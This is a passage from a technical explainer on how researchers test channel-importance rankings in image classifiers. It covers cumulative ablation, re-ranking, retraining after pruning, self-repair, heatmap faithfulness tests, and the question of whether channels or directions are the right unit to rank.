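Removing the top channels left the probability 0.22 lower than random removal did, while removing the bottom channels left it only 0.05 higher. At this level of removal, the ranking was therefore much better for identifying channels of above-average importance than those of below-average importance. Low-ranked channels still mattered. When almost all channels were gone, the probability fell sharply even in the run that had removed the lowest-ranked ones first, which the researchers attribute to the remaining channels no longer being varied enough.

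## Removing many channels: redundancy, compensation and retraining

Removing channels one at a time can miss the ones that decide an answer. In the four-channel example, removing channel 2 or channel 3 alone does not reduce accuracy, but removing both changes the answer from "cat" to "dog". Removing channels in groups, while leaving the remaining weights unchanged, can reveal these joint effects. Pruning researchers usually retrain the network after removing channels, so their results show what the network can relearn rather than which channels it originally used.

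### Three removal orders

In cumulative ablation, researchers remove more and more channels in a fixed order and record the outcome after each step. They test a ranking by comparing three orders: most important first, least important first and random. In the example, ranking channels by their contribution to the margin gives 2, 3, 1, 4 as the first order and 4, 1, 3, 2 as the second. The table shows results for zero ablation, with the random results averaged over all possible orders and ties counted as wrong answers.

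| Channels removed | Margin, most important first | Margin, random | Margin, least important first | "Cat", most important first | "Cat", random | "Cat", least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.875 | 4 | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.25 | 4 | No | 83% | Yes |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.625 | 2 | No | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0% | No |

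The area under a curve is the average outcome over the whole run. For the margin, the three areas are −0.31, 1.25 and 2.81, so the area for the random order is 1.56 above the first and 1.56 below the last. These two gaps are equal if each channel adds a fixed amount to the outcome and the first and last orders are the reverse of each other. For the answer "cat", the gaps are 0.33 and 0.17, so the effects of removing channels do not simply add up for that outcome.

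A large area between the curves means that the ranking separates important channels from unimportant ones, but the shape of the curves also matters. *CI-ICM* (2026), a system that compresses images for object-detection programs, ranks 192 channels and removes them starting with the lowest-ranked. Detection precision degraded once about 160 had been removed. The lowest-ranked channels can therefore be removed as a group, but the flat part of the curve doesn't show whether they are ranked correctly within that group.

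Removing parts of a network in opposite orders can give very different accuracy curves. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) ranks single connections, not channels, by a geometric property of the network's wiring. On small image classifiers, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed connections from one end of the ranking, but hardly changed when they removed most of those at the other end.

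Areas can also be used to compare scores for ranking channels. Safaai and colleagues pruned 11 combinations of network and dataset. Ranking channels by how easily others in the layer could replace them gave an area 0.080 larger, on average, than the best ranking by relevance to the task. The advantage over a gradient score was smaller, at 0.044, and appeared in nine of the 11 cases. Replaceability matters more in a cumulative test than in single removals because a channel's possible replacements may be removed next.

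When removals accumulate, a single random run is not enough for the random curve, because one unlucky early removal affects every later point. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tests rankings of attention heads, components that move information between words in a language model. It compares each ranking with five random orders, removing heads cumulatively and measuring performance after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 removals, then at widening intervals. The random orders match the ranked ones in the number of heads removed but not in their layers, so part of the performance gap between them may reflect differences between layers.

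### Re-ranking after each removal

A ranking computed on the intact network can become outdated after the first removal. Removing channel 3 from the intact network does not reduce accuracy, but once channel 2 is gone, channel 3 is the only channel whose removal alone changes the answer. Re-ranking by lost accuracy would then put channel 3 at the top. In the original ranking, all four channels tie, so a run that starts with the least important ones might remove channels 2 and 3 in its first two steps. Re-ranking tends to make accuracy fall sooner when the most important channels are removed first, and later when the least important ones are.

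Removing channels one at a time can also make them look more important than they are. *Pruning CNN's with linear filter ensembles* (2020) describes two filters that counteract each other. Suppose the margin is 2 with both filters present, and one adds 3 to it while the other subtracts 3. Removing the first filter alone lowers the margin to −1 and changes the answer, so that filter ranks high, but removing both leaves the margin at 2.

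For these reasons Wang removes only a few low-scoring units at a time and recomputes all the scores after each step. The remaining weights stay fixed, so retraining cannot hide the damage. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) changes the removal order whenever accuracy drops. On VGG16, this change alone increased the area under the accuracy curve, because it protected critical filters that had scored low.

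Re-ranking after each removal does not always help. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from language models and found that re-ranking did better overall than ranking once, but slightly worse on a few test sets. So choosing the least useful layer at every step does not guarantee the best final set.

Re-ranking the remaining channels after each removal also requires far more computation than ranking them once. For a layer of 512 channels, ranking once by single removal takes 512 evaluations, while re-ranking until none are left takes 512 + 511 + … + 1 = 131,328.

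The two procedures support different claims about a classifier's decision. Removing channels in a fixed order tests a ranking made on the intact network. Re-ranking the remaining channels as others are removed is a way to search for a small set whose joint removal does great damage, as the greedy search for single classes did. Later choices are made on an already damaged network, so the tenth channel selected may not be the tenth most important in the original.

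### Random removal and memorised labels

The curve from removing units in random order also describes the network itself. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after shuffling the labels of some or all of the training images. A network can learn a shuffled label only by memorising it. They then set more and more units to zero, in ten random orders. In the two convolutional networks, they removed channels only from the last three layers.

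Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on true labels, although a higher share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall. The researchers measured accuracy on the training images because a network cannot predict random labels for new images. They explain that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to hold something the network needs. Adding random noise to all units at once gave the same result on digits and CIFAR-10.

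The pattern also held with true labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 networks trained with 96 different settings, the rank correlation between the area under the random curve and accuracy on new images was 0.914.

With dropout, the digit networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed reached the share switched off in training. Beyond that, accuracy fell much faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on true ones. The researchers suggest that a network can adapt to dropout by storing a few copies of each piece of information, so it keeps its accuracy until the last copy is removed. Batch normalisation made networks substantially more robust across the full range of removals.

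A steep fall in accuracy when the most important channels are removed first is hard to interpret without also removing channels from the same network in random order. If removing the top tenth of channels lowers one network's accuracy by 30 points and another's by 10, the difference may come from how the networks were trained rather than from the quality of the two rankings.

### Damage greater than the sum of single removals

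To measure a joint effect, a researcher can subtract the damage of the two single removals from the damage of removing both:

$$I_{ab} = D_{ab} - D_a - D_b$$

For channels 2 and 3, the damage from removing both minus the damage from removing each alone is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 for the margin and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for accuracy on this one image. Channel 3 adds 2 to the margin whether or not channel 2 is present, so it does not make up for the loss. The answer stays correct after a single removal only because the margin was large enough. Removing two channels can therefore reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the separate reductions even when neither channel compensates for the other.

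Spare capacity can also differ between layers. Wang, Li and Wang (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Network Pruning with Structural Redundancy Reduction*, model a layer as working normally while its channels' total contribution stays above a threshold. Suppose a narrow layer needs a total of 9 and has 9.2, from eight channels that contribute 1 each and two that contribute 0.6 each. A wide layer needs 50 and has 100 channels that contribute 1 each. A ranking of all 110 channels by contribution puts a 0.6 channel last, but removing it leaves the narrow layer with 8.6, below its threshold, while removing any one channel from the wide layer does no harm. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for layers with very many channels, and conclude that even random pruning in the most redundant layer can work better than pruning the lowest-ranked channels across the whole network.

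Measured damage would avoid the first mistake in this example, because it gives every channel in the wide layer a score of zero. But those scores would not predict the damage from the 51st removal, which brings the total down to 49, because removing a single channel cannot show how much spare capacity a layer has.

Kousar and Zia measured such effects in full-sized image classifiers by removing all Mamba blocks or all attention blocks of a MambaVision model at once. The models come in three sizes, T, S and B. The table gives the fall in ImageNet accuracy, then the ratio of that fall to the sum of the falls from removing each block alone. The last two columns give the same two measures for size-matched nulls, the shuffled disturbances described earlier.

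| Model and group | Fall (points) | Ratio to sum | Fall with nulls (points) | Ratio to sum with nulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, Mamba | 3.9 | 3.67 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| T, attention | 20.6 | 6.96 | 7.8 | 2.52 |
| S, Mamba | 3.1 | 4.04 | 1.5 | 1.87 |
| S, attention | 9.3 | 5.20 | 3.8 | 2.05 |
| B, Mamba | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0.4 | 1.59 |
| B, attention | 9.1 | 8.44 | 1.1 | 1.39 |

The nulls in the table use one shuffle for all blocks of a group within a stage, a run of neighbouring layers that work at the same resolution. Shuffling each block's disturbance separately would destroy any shared direction and make the null too mild. Two disturbances of size 1 that push the network's state in the same direction add up to a disturbance of size 2, while two at right angles give only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

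Even so, removing a real group did two to eight times as much damage as its null. Kousar and Zia had found that removing a single block did hardly more damage than its null, so the joint removals show a dependence on the blocks' content that the single removals did not.

The evidence from pairs is weaker. Of 66 pairs in the smallest model, nine did significantly more damage together than the sum of their single effects. All nine were pairs of the same type, and seven were direct neighbours. Two neighbouring pairs of different types did not show this effect, so adjacency is not enough. When Kousar and Zia tested the four strongest pairs against nulls with a shared shuffle, only one did significantly more damage than its null. For most of these pairs, two disturbances of the same size and alignment would have compounded almost as much.

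A group of convolutional channels could behave like these blocks. One could test this similarly, by removing the whole group, removing each channel on its own, and repeating both with aligned nulls.

### Two accounts of compensation

Compensation means that a behaviour survives ablation because other parts of the network make up for the loss. An answer can survive without any other channel changing if the winning class had enough margin to spare. In a stronger form of compensation, often called self-repair, later parts of the network contribute more after the removal than they did before.

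A later channel could do this in two ways. Suppose channel A adds its activation $A$, normally 4, directly to the margin. A counterweight channel always subtracts $A/2$ from the margin. A backup channel adds $\max(0, 2 - A)$, which is zero unless $A$ falls below 2.

| Activation of A | Counterweight's contribution | Margin with counterweight | Backup's contribution | Margin with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
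| 4 (intact) | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases, removing A takes away a direct contribution of 4 but lowers the margin by only 2, because the later channel's contribution rises by 2. An experimenter who only removes A cannot tell the cases apart, although they support different conclusions about A's importance. With the counterweight, A's net effect in the intact network was 2, so the drop in the margin measures it correctly. With the backup, A was supplying the whole margin of 4, so the drop reflects only half of A's contribution.

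Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair in language models comes from counterweights. They propose to weaken a component by degrees instead of deleting it. They take two nearly identical inputs with opposite correct answers, such as a true and a false statement. If the component's activation is $a$ on the first and $a'$ on the second, the dose $\lambda$ sets it to

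$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a - a')$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component's activation unchanged, −1 replaces it with the activation from the opposite statement, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose. If the original activation is 4 and the opposite one is 2, a dose of 0 gives 3, but zero ablation is a dose of −3, far beyond a complete swap. The dose in zero ablation varies from one input to the next, and the experimenter does not choose it.

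The paper's linear law describes how a later unit $r$ responds:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the unit's contribution to the margin of the right answer, $\text{own}_r$ is the part of that contribution that does not depend on the dose, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A counterweight has a negative slope, so its contribution rises as the dose falls. A unit with a positive slope, which the paper calls a relay, passes the signal on.

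Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on four language models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They changed the dose of these neurons and measured 81 later units, chosen because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 units, 52 of which were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, seven of ten attention heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

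As Ahmad and colleagues describe it, an earlier systematic study by Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to layer normalisation, which rescales a model's activations, and partly to a small number of neurons that counteract an earlier component, and do so less when it is removed. The study concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. In the new experiments, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also treats compensation as a change that follows damage. It removes a main circuit, looks for weak components that have become important, and concludes that a map of the intact model cannot describe a self-repairing one. On the dose account, much of that change would be predictable from slopes already present in the intact model.

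The evidence for counterweights is good within these limits, but it does not rule out backups in general. Thirteen of the 81 units failed the test. The researchers studied one main task and selected units whose weights had a readable meaning. The fitted lines describe averages over hundreds of statement pairs, and an average can look straight even if the response to each pair changes abruptly, as long as the changes happen at different doses. The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, because the response levels off beyond a full swap, and zero ablation can fall outside that range.

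The law has not been tested in convolutional networks, and there are reasons to expect differences. A ReLU can compute the backup in the table exactly, so a network built from ReLUs can easily produce a bend where the law predicts a straight line. Unlike layer normalisation, batch normalisation in evaluation mode cannot rescale activations in response to a removal. A channel is a grid, so each position would have its own dose. Photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect, but an experimenter could edit one object in a photograph, move a channel in steps from its activations on the original to those on the edited version, and measure the contribution of each later channel at every step. A straight line would support the counterweight account, and a flat stretch followed by a rise would point to a backup.

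### Removal followed by retraining

Retraining changes the remaining weights, so it can restore an answer in a way the original network never used. Suppose the network in the four-channel example loses channels 2 and 3 and answers "dog". Raising the cat weight of channel 1 from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 4 to the margin and brings it back to 2.5. Channel 1 now supplies all the evidence for "cat", although it contributed nothing to the margin before. If channel 1 responds to fur, this change would also make the network mislabel dogs, so a real network would have to change its filters as well.

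Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, tested how much the choice of channels matters when a network is retrained after pruning. They pruned VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, one layer at a time from the last convolutional layer to the first, with a short round of retraining after each layer and a longer one at the end. The unpruned network was 69% accurate. The first three columns of numbers give final accuracy after retraining on a tenth of the training images, and the last column gives it after retraining on all of them.

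| Filters removed by | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| L1 norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| Share of zeros | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% | 67.1% |
| Size of gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

Random choice did about as well as most of the scores. The L1 norm was better by about two points, but its lead shrank to 0.6 with more training images. On ResNet-50, random choice was slightly better than the L1 norm at every level. Mittal and colleagues conclude that networks recover because they are adaptable, whatever the pruning criterion. They did not test gradient times activation, which predicts the damage from removal better than the scores in the table.

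They also report that removing channels at random did no more immediate damage than removing them by score, except in the first four layers. This comparison doesn't isolate immediate damage, because they had already retrained the network after pruning each later layer.

A longer version of the study, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), shows that accuracy recovers mainly through changes in the convolutional layers. Retraining all layers restored accuracy to 67%, retraining only the convolutional layers restored it to 66.2%, and retraining only the fully connected layers at the end gave 8%. If the surviving channels had already held the necessary information in usable form, the retrained final layers should have been able to use it, so the filters themselves had to change. *Demystifying Neural Network Filter Pruning* (2018) reached a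 similar conclusion by visualising filters, whose function changed markedly during retraining.

Researchers disagree about whether a pruned network benefits from the weights it inherits. In the longer study, a half-size VGG-16 trained from scratch reached only 61.9% accuracy. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), however, found that pruned and retrained networks did no better than the same small networks trained from random weights. It concluded that the number of channels left in each layer matters more than which weights survive. The results may conflict because the two groups trained their small networks for different lengths of time. In either case, good accuracy after retraining does not show which channels the large network relied on.

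### Comparisons with random pruning since 2018

Later work partly confirmed Mittal and colleagues' result. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) found that choosing channels at random worked about as well as choosing them by L1 norm, particularly when removing only a few. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) used random pruning as a common baseline and found that newer criteria did no better than simple norms.

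The clearest recent comparison comes from a language model. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) removes channels from a large hybrid model's state-space layers, which process text as a sequence. After moderate pruning, the model scored 68.8 on a set of benchmarks when the researchers chose channels by their contribution, and 7.4 when they chose at random. Distillation, which retrains the pruned model to imitate the original, closed this gap. The scores after distillation therefore don't show how heavily the intact model depended on some of its channels. When the researchers removed most of the channels, choosing by contribution still gave higher scores even after distillation.

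*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* reports a similar dependence on the amount removed in four image classifiers. Pruning channels at random and pruning by either of two scores gave similar accuracy up to 90% pruning. At 98%, the better score kept ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, at 82.2% on CIFAR-100, only 1.5 points above random choice at 80.7%, while the other score did worse than random at 80.2%. With so few channels left, a random set is more likely to lack some kind of information altogether.

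Two other recent papers also find that the choice of what to remove matters less when the remaining weights can adapt. *S4oP* (2026) prunes small state-space models by removing channels at random, on the grounds that performance depends on how many channels each layer loses and that fine-tuning repairs local damage. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares criteria for removing single weights from language models. Results differed greatly between criteria before the remaining weights were readjusted, but after readjustment these differences faded as model size increased.

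The number of pruning rounds can also affect the result. In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) compared pruning a network in one step with pruning it over repeated rounds of ranking, removal and retraining. One step worked better at low pruning levels, and repeated rounds worked better at high ones. With repeated rounds, each ranking after the first is based on a retrained network, so even a good final result is weak evidence of how important the channels were in the original.

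The ranking of channels by importance can stay mostly the same after retraining. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) pruned a model that predicts the behaviour of atoms, and compared the importance of its 128 remaining channels before and after retraining. The rank correlation was 0.81, and 14 of the top 16 channels were the same, compared with about two expected by chance. But this comparison covers only the channels that survived pruning. How much the original network depended on the removed channels has to be measured before any weights change. Even if retraining restored the 23 points that AlexNet lost on youth hostels without its bed channel, the original network would still have depended on that channel for them.

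## Whether a ranking shows what the network relies on

Removing a channel can show that it affects a classifier's answer, but not which part of the photograph the channel responded to. Ranking channels by how much their removal harms the classifier therefore can't establish on its own that a network recognises bedrooms by their beds. To test that, a researcher has to change the image as well as the channels, or train a network on images in which only one known feature separates the classes.

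### A bed channel that also responds to curtains

People who explain a decision by pointing to a high-ranking channel usually make three claims, none of which follows from the others: that the channel affects the output, that it detects a named feature, and that the decision depends on that feature.

Suppose a channel in a scene classifier responds to both beds and curtains. Each unit of its pooled activation adds 1 to the margin between "bedroom" and the highest-scoring other class, and the other channels together subtract 1 from that margin.

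| Photograph | Activation from the bed | Activation from the curtains | Margin | Margin without the channel | Margin with the bed painted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bed, narrow curtains | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Corner of a bed, wide curtains | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −1 | 2 |

Removing the channel changes the label of both rooms, but painting out the beds changes only the label of the room with the large bed. The other room keeps its label because the channel was responding mostly to the curtains. A researcher who only removed the channel, knowing that it responds to beds, might therefore wrongly conclude that the network recognised both rooms by their beds. In a real photograph, the painted patch could itself activate some channels, so an experimenter should compare its effect with that of an equally large patch elsewhere in the picture.

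A channel can also detect a nameable feature without having much effect on the output. Leavitt and Morcos, in their paper on falsifiable research, cite a well-known neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A later study found that removing it hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. Conversely, a channel that responds to a mixture of textures nobody can describe may affect many of the network's answers. A network can also base its decisions on beds without depending on any one bed channel, if two of them can substitute for each other.

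The name given to a channel may itself be wrong. One way to name a neuron is to search for the image that activates it most. Leavitt and Morcos repeat the example of a neuron that responds to random static, for which this search may produce a plain grey square. Grey is the average of all static, but it looks nothing like the images that normally activate the neuron. Matching channels with labelled concepts over many images, as Zhou and colleagues did, guards against this error, but it still describes only what a channel responds to, not how later layers use it.

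### The same answer through different channels

Heatmaps raise a similar problem. In the insertion test, a common check on them, a researcher starts with a blank picture and restores the photograph's pixels in steps, beginning with those the heatmap marks as most important. The insertion score is the average probability of the predicted class over all the steps. A high score shows that the marked pixels are enough to produce the answer. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, point out that it does not show whether the network reaches the answer in the same way as on the intact photograph. They test this by removing channels:

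1. They run the intact photograph through VGG16 or ResNet-50 and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. In the last convolutional block, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50, they find the channel whose removal lowers that probability most and set it to zero. They repeat this with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less. The removed channels form the set $S$.
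3. They run the insertion test on the intact network, which gives a score $A$, and again with $S$ removed at every step, which gives $A_{-S}$.
4. They divide the scores to get the share that survives:

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

They choose $S$ separately for each photograph, before looking at any heatmap, and use the same set to test every heatmap method.

In the four-channel example, this procedure removes channels 2 and 3, which lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.924 to 0.182. If a partly restored photograph activates all four channels at half strength, the probability of "cat" is 0.777 with every channel present and 0.321 without channels 2 and 3, a ratio of 0.41. Suppose the network also has a fifth channel that is silent on the photograph but raises the margin by 1 for each unit of activation. An altered picture that activates only this channel, at a strength of 4, gives "cat"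 a probability of 0.982. Removing channels 2 and 3 has no effect on that picture, so its ratio is 1. The network still answers "cat", but it relies on a channel that it did not use on the photograph.

To see whether this happens in real networks, Zhang and McMillan built a heatmap method that optimises the insertion test directly. It adjusts a set of nested masks to raise the class's logit as far as possible while keeping a fixed share of the image. They also made a constrained version, which blocks any optimisation step that would move an activation further from its value on the intact photograph. The table compares both versions with three existing methods on 3,000 ImageNet images. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, and FG-VCE uses Shapley values to divide the image into regions.

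| Heatmap method | Insertion score, VGG16 | Ratio, VGG16 | Insertion score, ResNet-50 | Ratio, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| FG-VCE | 0.487 | 0.418 | 0.566 | 0.457 |
| Direct optimisation, constrained | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Direct optimisation | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |

Direct optimisation gets by far the highest insertion scores, but it keeps about 80% of its score after the channels that supported the original answer are removed. Ordinary methods keep about 36% to 46%. When the same number of random channels is removed from VGG16, all methods keep about 99.5%.

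A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang and McMillan ran the optimisation on a black picture, targeting each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network did not already predict in turn. The optimisation produced the target class in 94.7% of cases on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet-50. A black picture contains no evidence for any of these classes, so the optimisation must have created that evidence. The constrained version in the table succeeded in only 0.1% of cases.

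The ratio depends partly on when the removals stop. In VGG16's last block, the ratios for all methods except unconstrained optimisation were between 0.49 and 0.57 when Zhang and McMillan stopped at 75% of the original probability, and between 0.21 and 0.28 when they stopped at 25%. A ratio of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 60% of an explanation is faithful. The comparison between methods is more reliable. Over three layers and three stopping points, the ratio for unconstrained optimisation was always at least 0.726, and no other method's ratio was above 0.658.

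The random control removes the same number of channels but does not match how strongly they are active. A size-matched null like the one Kousar and Zia used would be stricter.

A low ratio does not show that a heatmap is trustworthy either. Another constrained version had a ratio of 0.424 on VGG16, within the ordinary range, but produced the requested class from a black picture in 95.2% of cases. Comparing activations directly can also mislead. Integrated gradients had a ratio of only 0.357 on VGG16, even though it moved the last block's activations further from their original direction than unconstrained optimisation did.

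Zhang and McMillan list other limits. They remove channels from one block at a time and replace them with zeros, which can create unnatural states. Replacing channels with their means sometimes gave ratios above 1, and they did not try replacing them with activations from other images. In a vision transformer, where they removed image patches instead of channels, direct optimisation no longer stood out on the test. Its ratio was 0.453, compared with 0.467 and 0.462 for two ordinary methods.

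The result also matters for channel rankings because tests of sufficiency alter a network in much the same way. If a network still outputs "ski resort" when only 20 channels remain, those channels can produce that output, but the intact network may have relied on others. One way to check is to repeat the removals on the intact photograph, as Zhang and McMillan do to find $S$.

### What a picture made from one channel contains

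Another way to find out what a channel contributes is to turn its activations back into a picture. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* starts from one channel in the last stage and traces its activations back to the pixels through the network's own derivatives. At several points along the way, it normalises the signal and applies a scale and offset. Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only these scales and offsets, so that the channels' pictures add up to the input photograph.

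A picture made from a channel for birds might be expected to show only the bird. In four convolutional networks, the pictures instead retained the whole scene, including the background. They differed mainly in texture, colour and the relative strength of different regions. The paper describes channel $k$'s picture as

$$V_k = C_k B + \delta_k$$

where $B$ is a scene pattern that all channels share, $C_k$ is its strength in channel $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the part specific to that channel. The shared pattern accounted for 77.4% of the pictures' energy (the sum of their squared pixel values) in ConvNeXt-Base on photographs of birds. In the strictest of four randomised controls, the figure was 15.2%.

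To obtain a picture for a class, the method multiplies each channel's picture by the weight that connects the channel to that class, and adds up the results:

$$\sum_k w_{ck} V_k = B\sum_k w_{ck}C_k + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\delta_k$$

If the positive and negative weights balance, what the channels' pictures share cancels out and the differences remain. For example, suppose one channel's picture has a brightness of 5 on the bird and 4 on the background, and another's has 3 and 4. With weights of 1 and −1, the sum is 2 on the bird and 0 on the background, so it shows only the bird even though both pictures also show the background.

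In photographs of birds, the bird received 42.5% of the energy in the sum over channels with positive weights, the same share in the sum over channels with negative weights, and 72.2% in the full sum. The objects in the two datasets of birds and pets cover roughly 40% to 55% of the image, so 42.5% is about what an even spread of energy would give. At least in these pictures, the channels that count in favour of a class do not pick out the object by themselves. They do so in combination with the channels that have negative weights, which a ranking that keeps only positive contributions would discard.

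The method probably accounts for some of the shared scene. Signals from all channels travel back through the same earlier layers, where the photograph has already switched each ReLU on or off, so every channel's picture is filtered in the same way. Training also favors channel pictures that resemble the photograph when combined. Without training, the pictures' energy was still spread widely, but their combined similarity to the photograph was only 0.014 (1 means identical), compared with 0.378 after training. A mild penalty for spread-out energy made the pictures more concentrated and raised the similarity to 0.472, so an accurate reconstruction does not require each picture to be as diffuse as in the standard version.

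The last calibration step adds the same constant colour to every channel's picture. This colour spreads its energy evenly and cancels when a class's weights add up to about zero. Part of the rise from 42.5% to 72.2% could therefore come from the colour cancelling. This cannot explain the whole rise, because the published examples show recognisable scenes in both partial sums. In a vision transformer tested on photographs of pets, the full sum did not favour the object more than both partial sums did, so the pattern may not apply beyond convolutional networks.

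The paper's removal experiment, described earlier, provides more direct evidence about the classifier. It ranked channels by how much their pictures concentrate on one Birman cat's tail, then tested that ranking on all Birman photographs. With 40% of channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was about 0.84 when the highest-ranked channels were removed first, 0.90 with random removal and 0.94 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. The gap widened with further removals, so the ranking, though based on a single photograph, does pick out channels that matter for Birmans in general.

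This does not show that the network recognises Birmans by their tails. Channels that are strongly active on a fluffy tail may respond to long fur anywhere on the cat. Removing the same channels might also lower the probabilities of other long-haired breeds, but the experiment measures only the probability of "Birman". To test whether the network relies on the tail, a researcher could compare this ranking with one based on the ears or the background, and measure how much painting out the tail lowers the probability of "Birman".

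### Channels or directions

All these tests treat the channel as the unit to rank, which may be wrong if the network stores a feature in a combination of channels. Suppose channel P responds to beds and curtains, and channel Q to curtains alone. The next layer can detect beds by subtracting Q from P.

Beds correspond to the direction $q = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ in the plane of P and Q. If P is 5 and Q is 2, removing this direction, as in the random-rotation control, changes both to 3.5.

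| Photograph | P | Q | Bed signal (P − Q) | Signal without P | Signal without Q | Signal without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and curtains | 5 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| Bed only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Curtains only | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Removing P lowers the bed signal in all three photographs, including the one without a bed. Removing Q creates a bed signal from curtains. Only removing the direction eliminates the signal when there is a bed and changes nothing when there isn't. A ranking would give P and Q each a position, but neither position would describe what the network does with beds.

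Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. It cited a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features in overlapping directions. If that is right, removing a channel damages several features at once, and researchers have to find the directions before they can produce a meaningful ranking.

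In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which covers both image and language models. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. On this account, flaws in the network's design overloaded its later layers, and weak tools for examining neurons made those layers look less interpretable than they were. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With later design improvements and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

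Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers can trust channel names more in recent networks than in AlexNet or VGG16, which are as old as InceptionV1 or older and supplied much of the evidence on single classes. But calling a channel easy to interpret only means that people can describe its responses. Even if every channel in a layer had an accurate name, researchers would still need to remove a ranked channel to show that it affects the answer, and edit images to show which feature it was responding to.

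*End-to-end Feature Alignment*, a March 2026 paper, takes the opposite view of ordinary networks and changes the design to deal with the problem. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, argue that standard layers shuffle and mix concepts because nothing ties channel 17 in one layer to channel 17 in the next. In their network, layer $L$ computes

$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\Big)$$

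where $F$ is the usual block of convolutions. The tanh function keeps each new contribution between −1 and 1, so a channel can change only a little from layer to layer. At the end, the network assigns a fixed group of channels to each class and takes the average of their activations as the class's score.

This design makes channels easy to rank because every channel in a class's group has the same positive weight. The most active channel in the last layer therefore also contributes most to the score, which is not true of an ordinary network. But the design only determines which class a channel supports. On a photograph of a stork, the early layers also responded to the grass in the background, and the network suppressed this response only after the ninth layer. A "stork" channel could depend on the bird, its surroundings or both, and it would have the same label in each case. The heatmaps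 Farvardin and Chapman made from the channels scored well, but not as well as methods that repeatedly hide parts of the image.

### Evidence from language models

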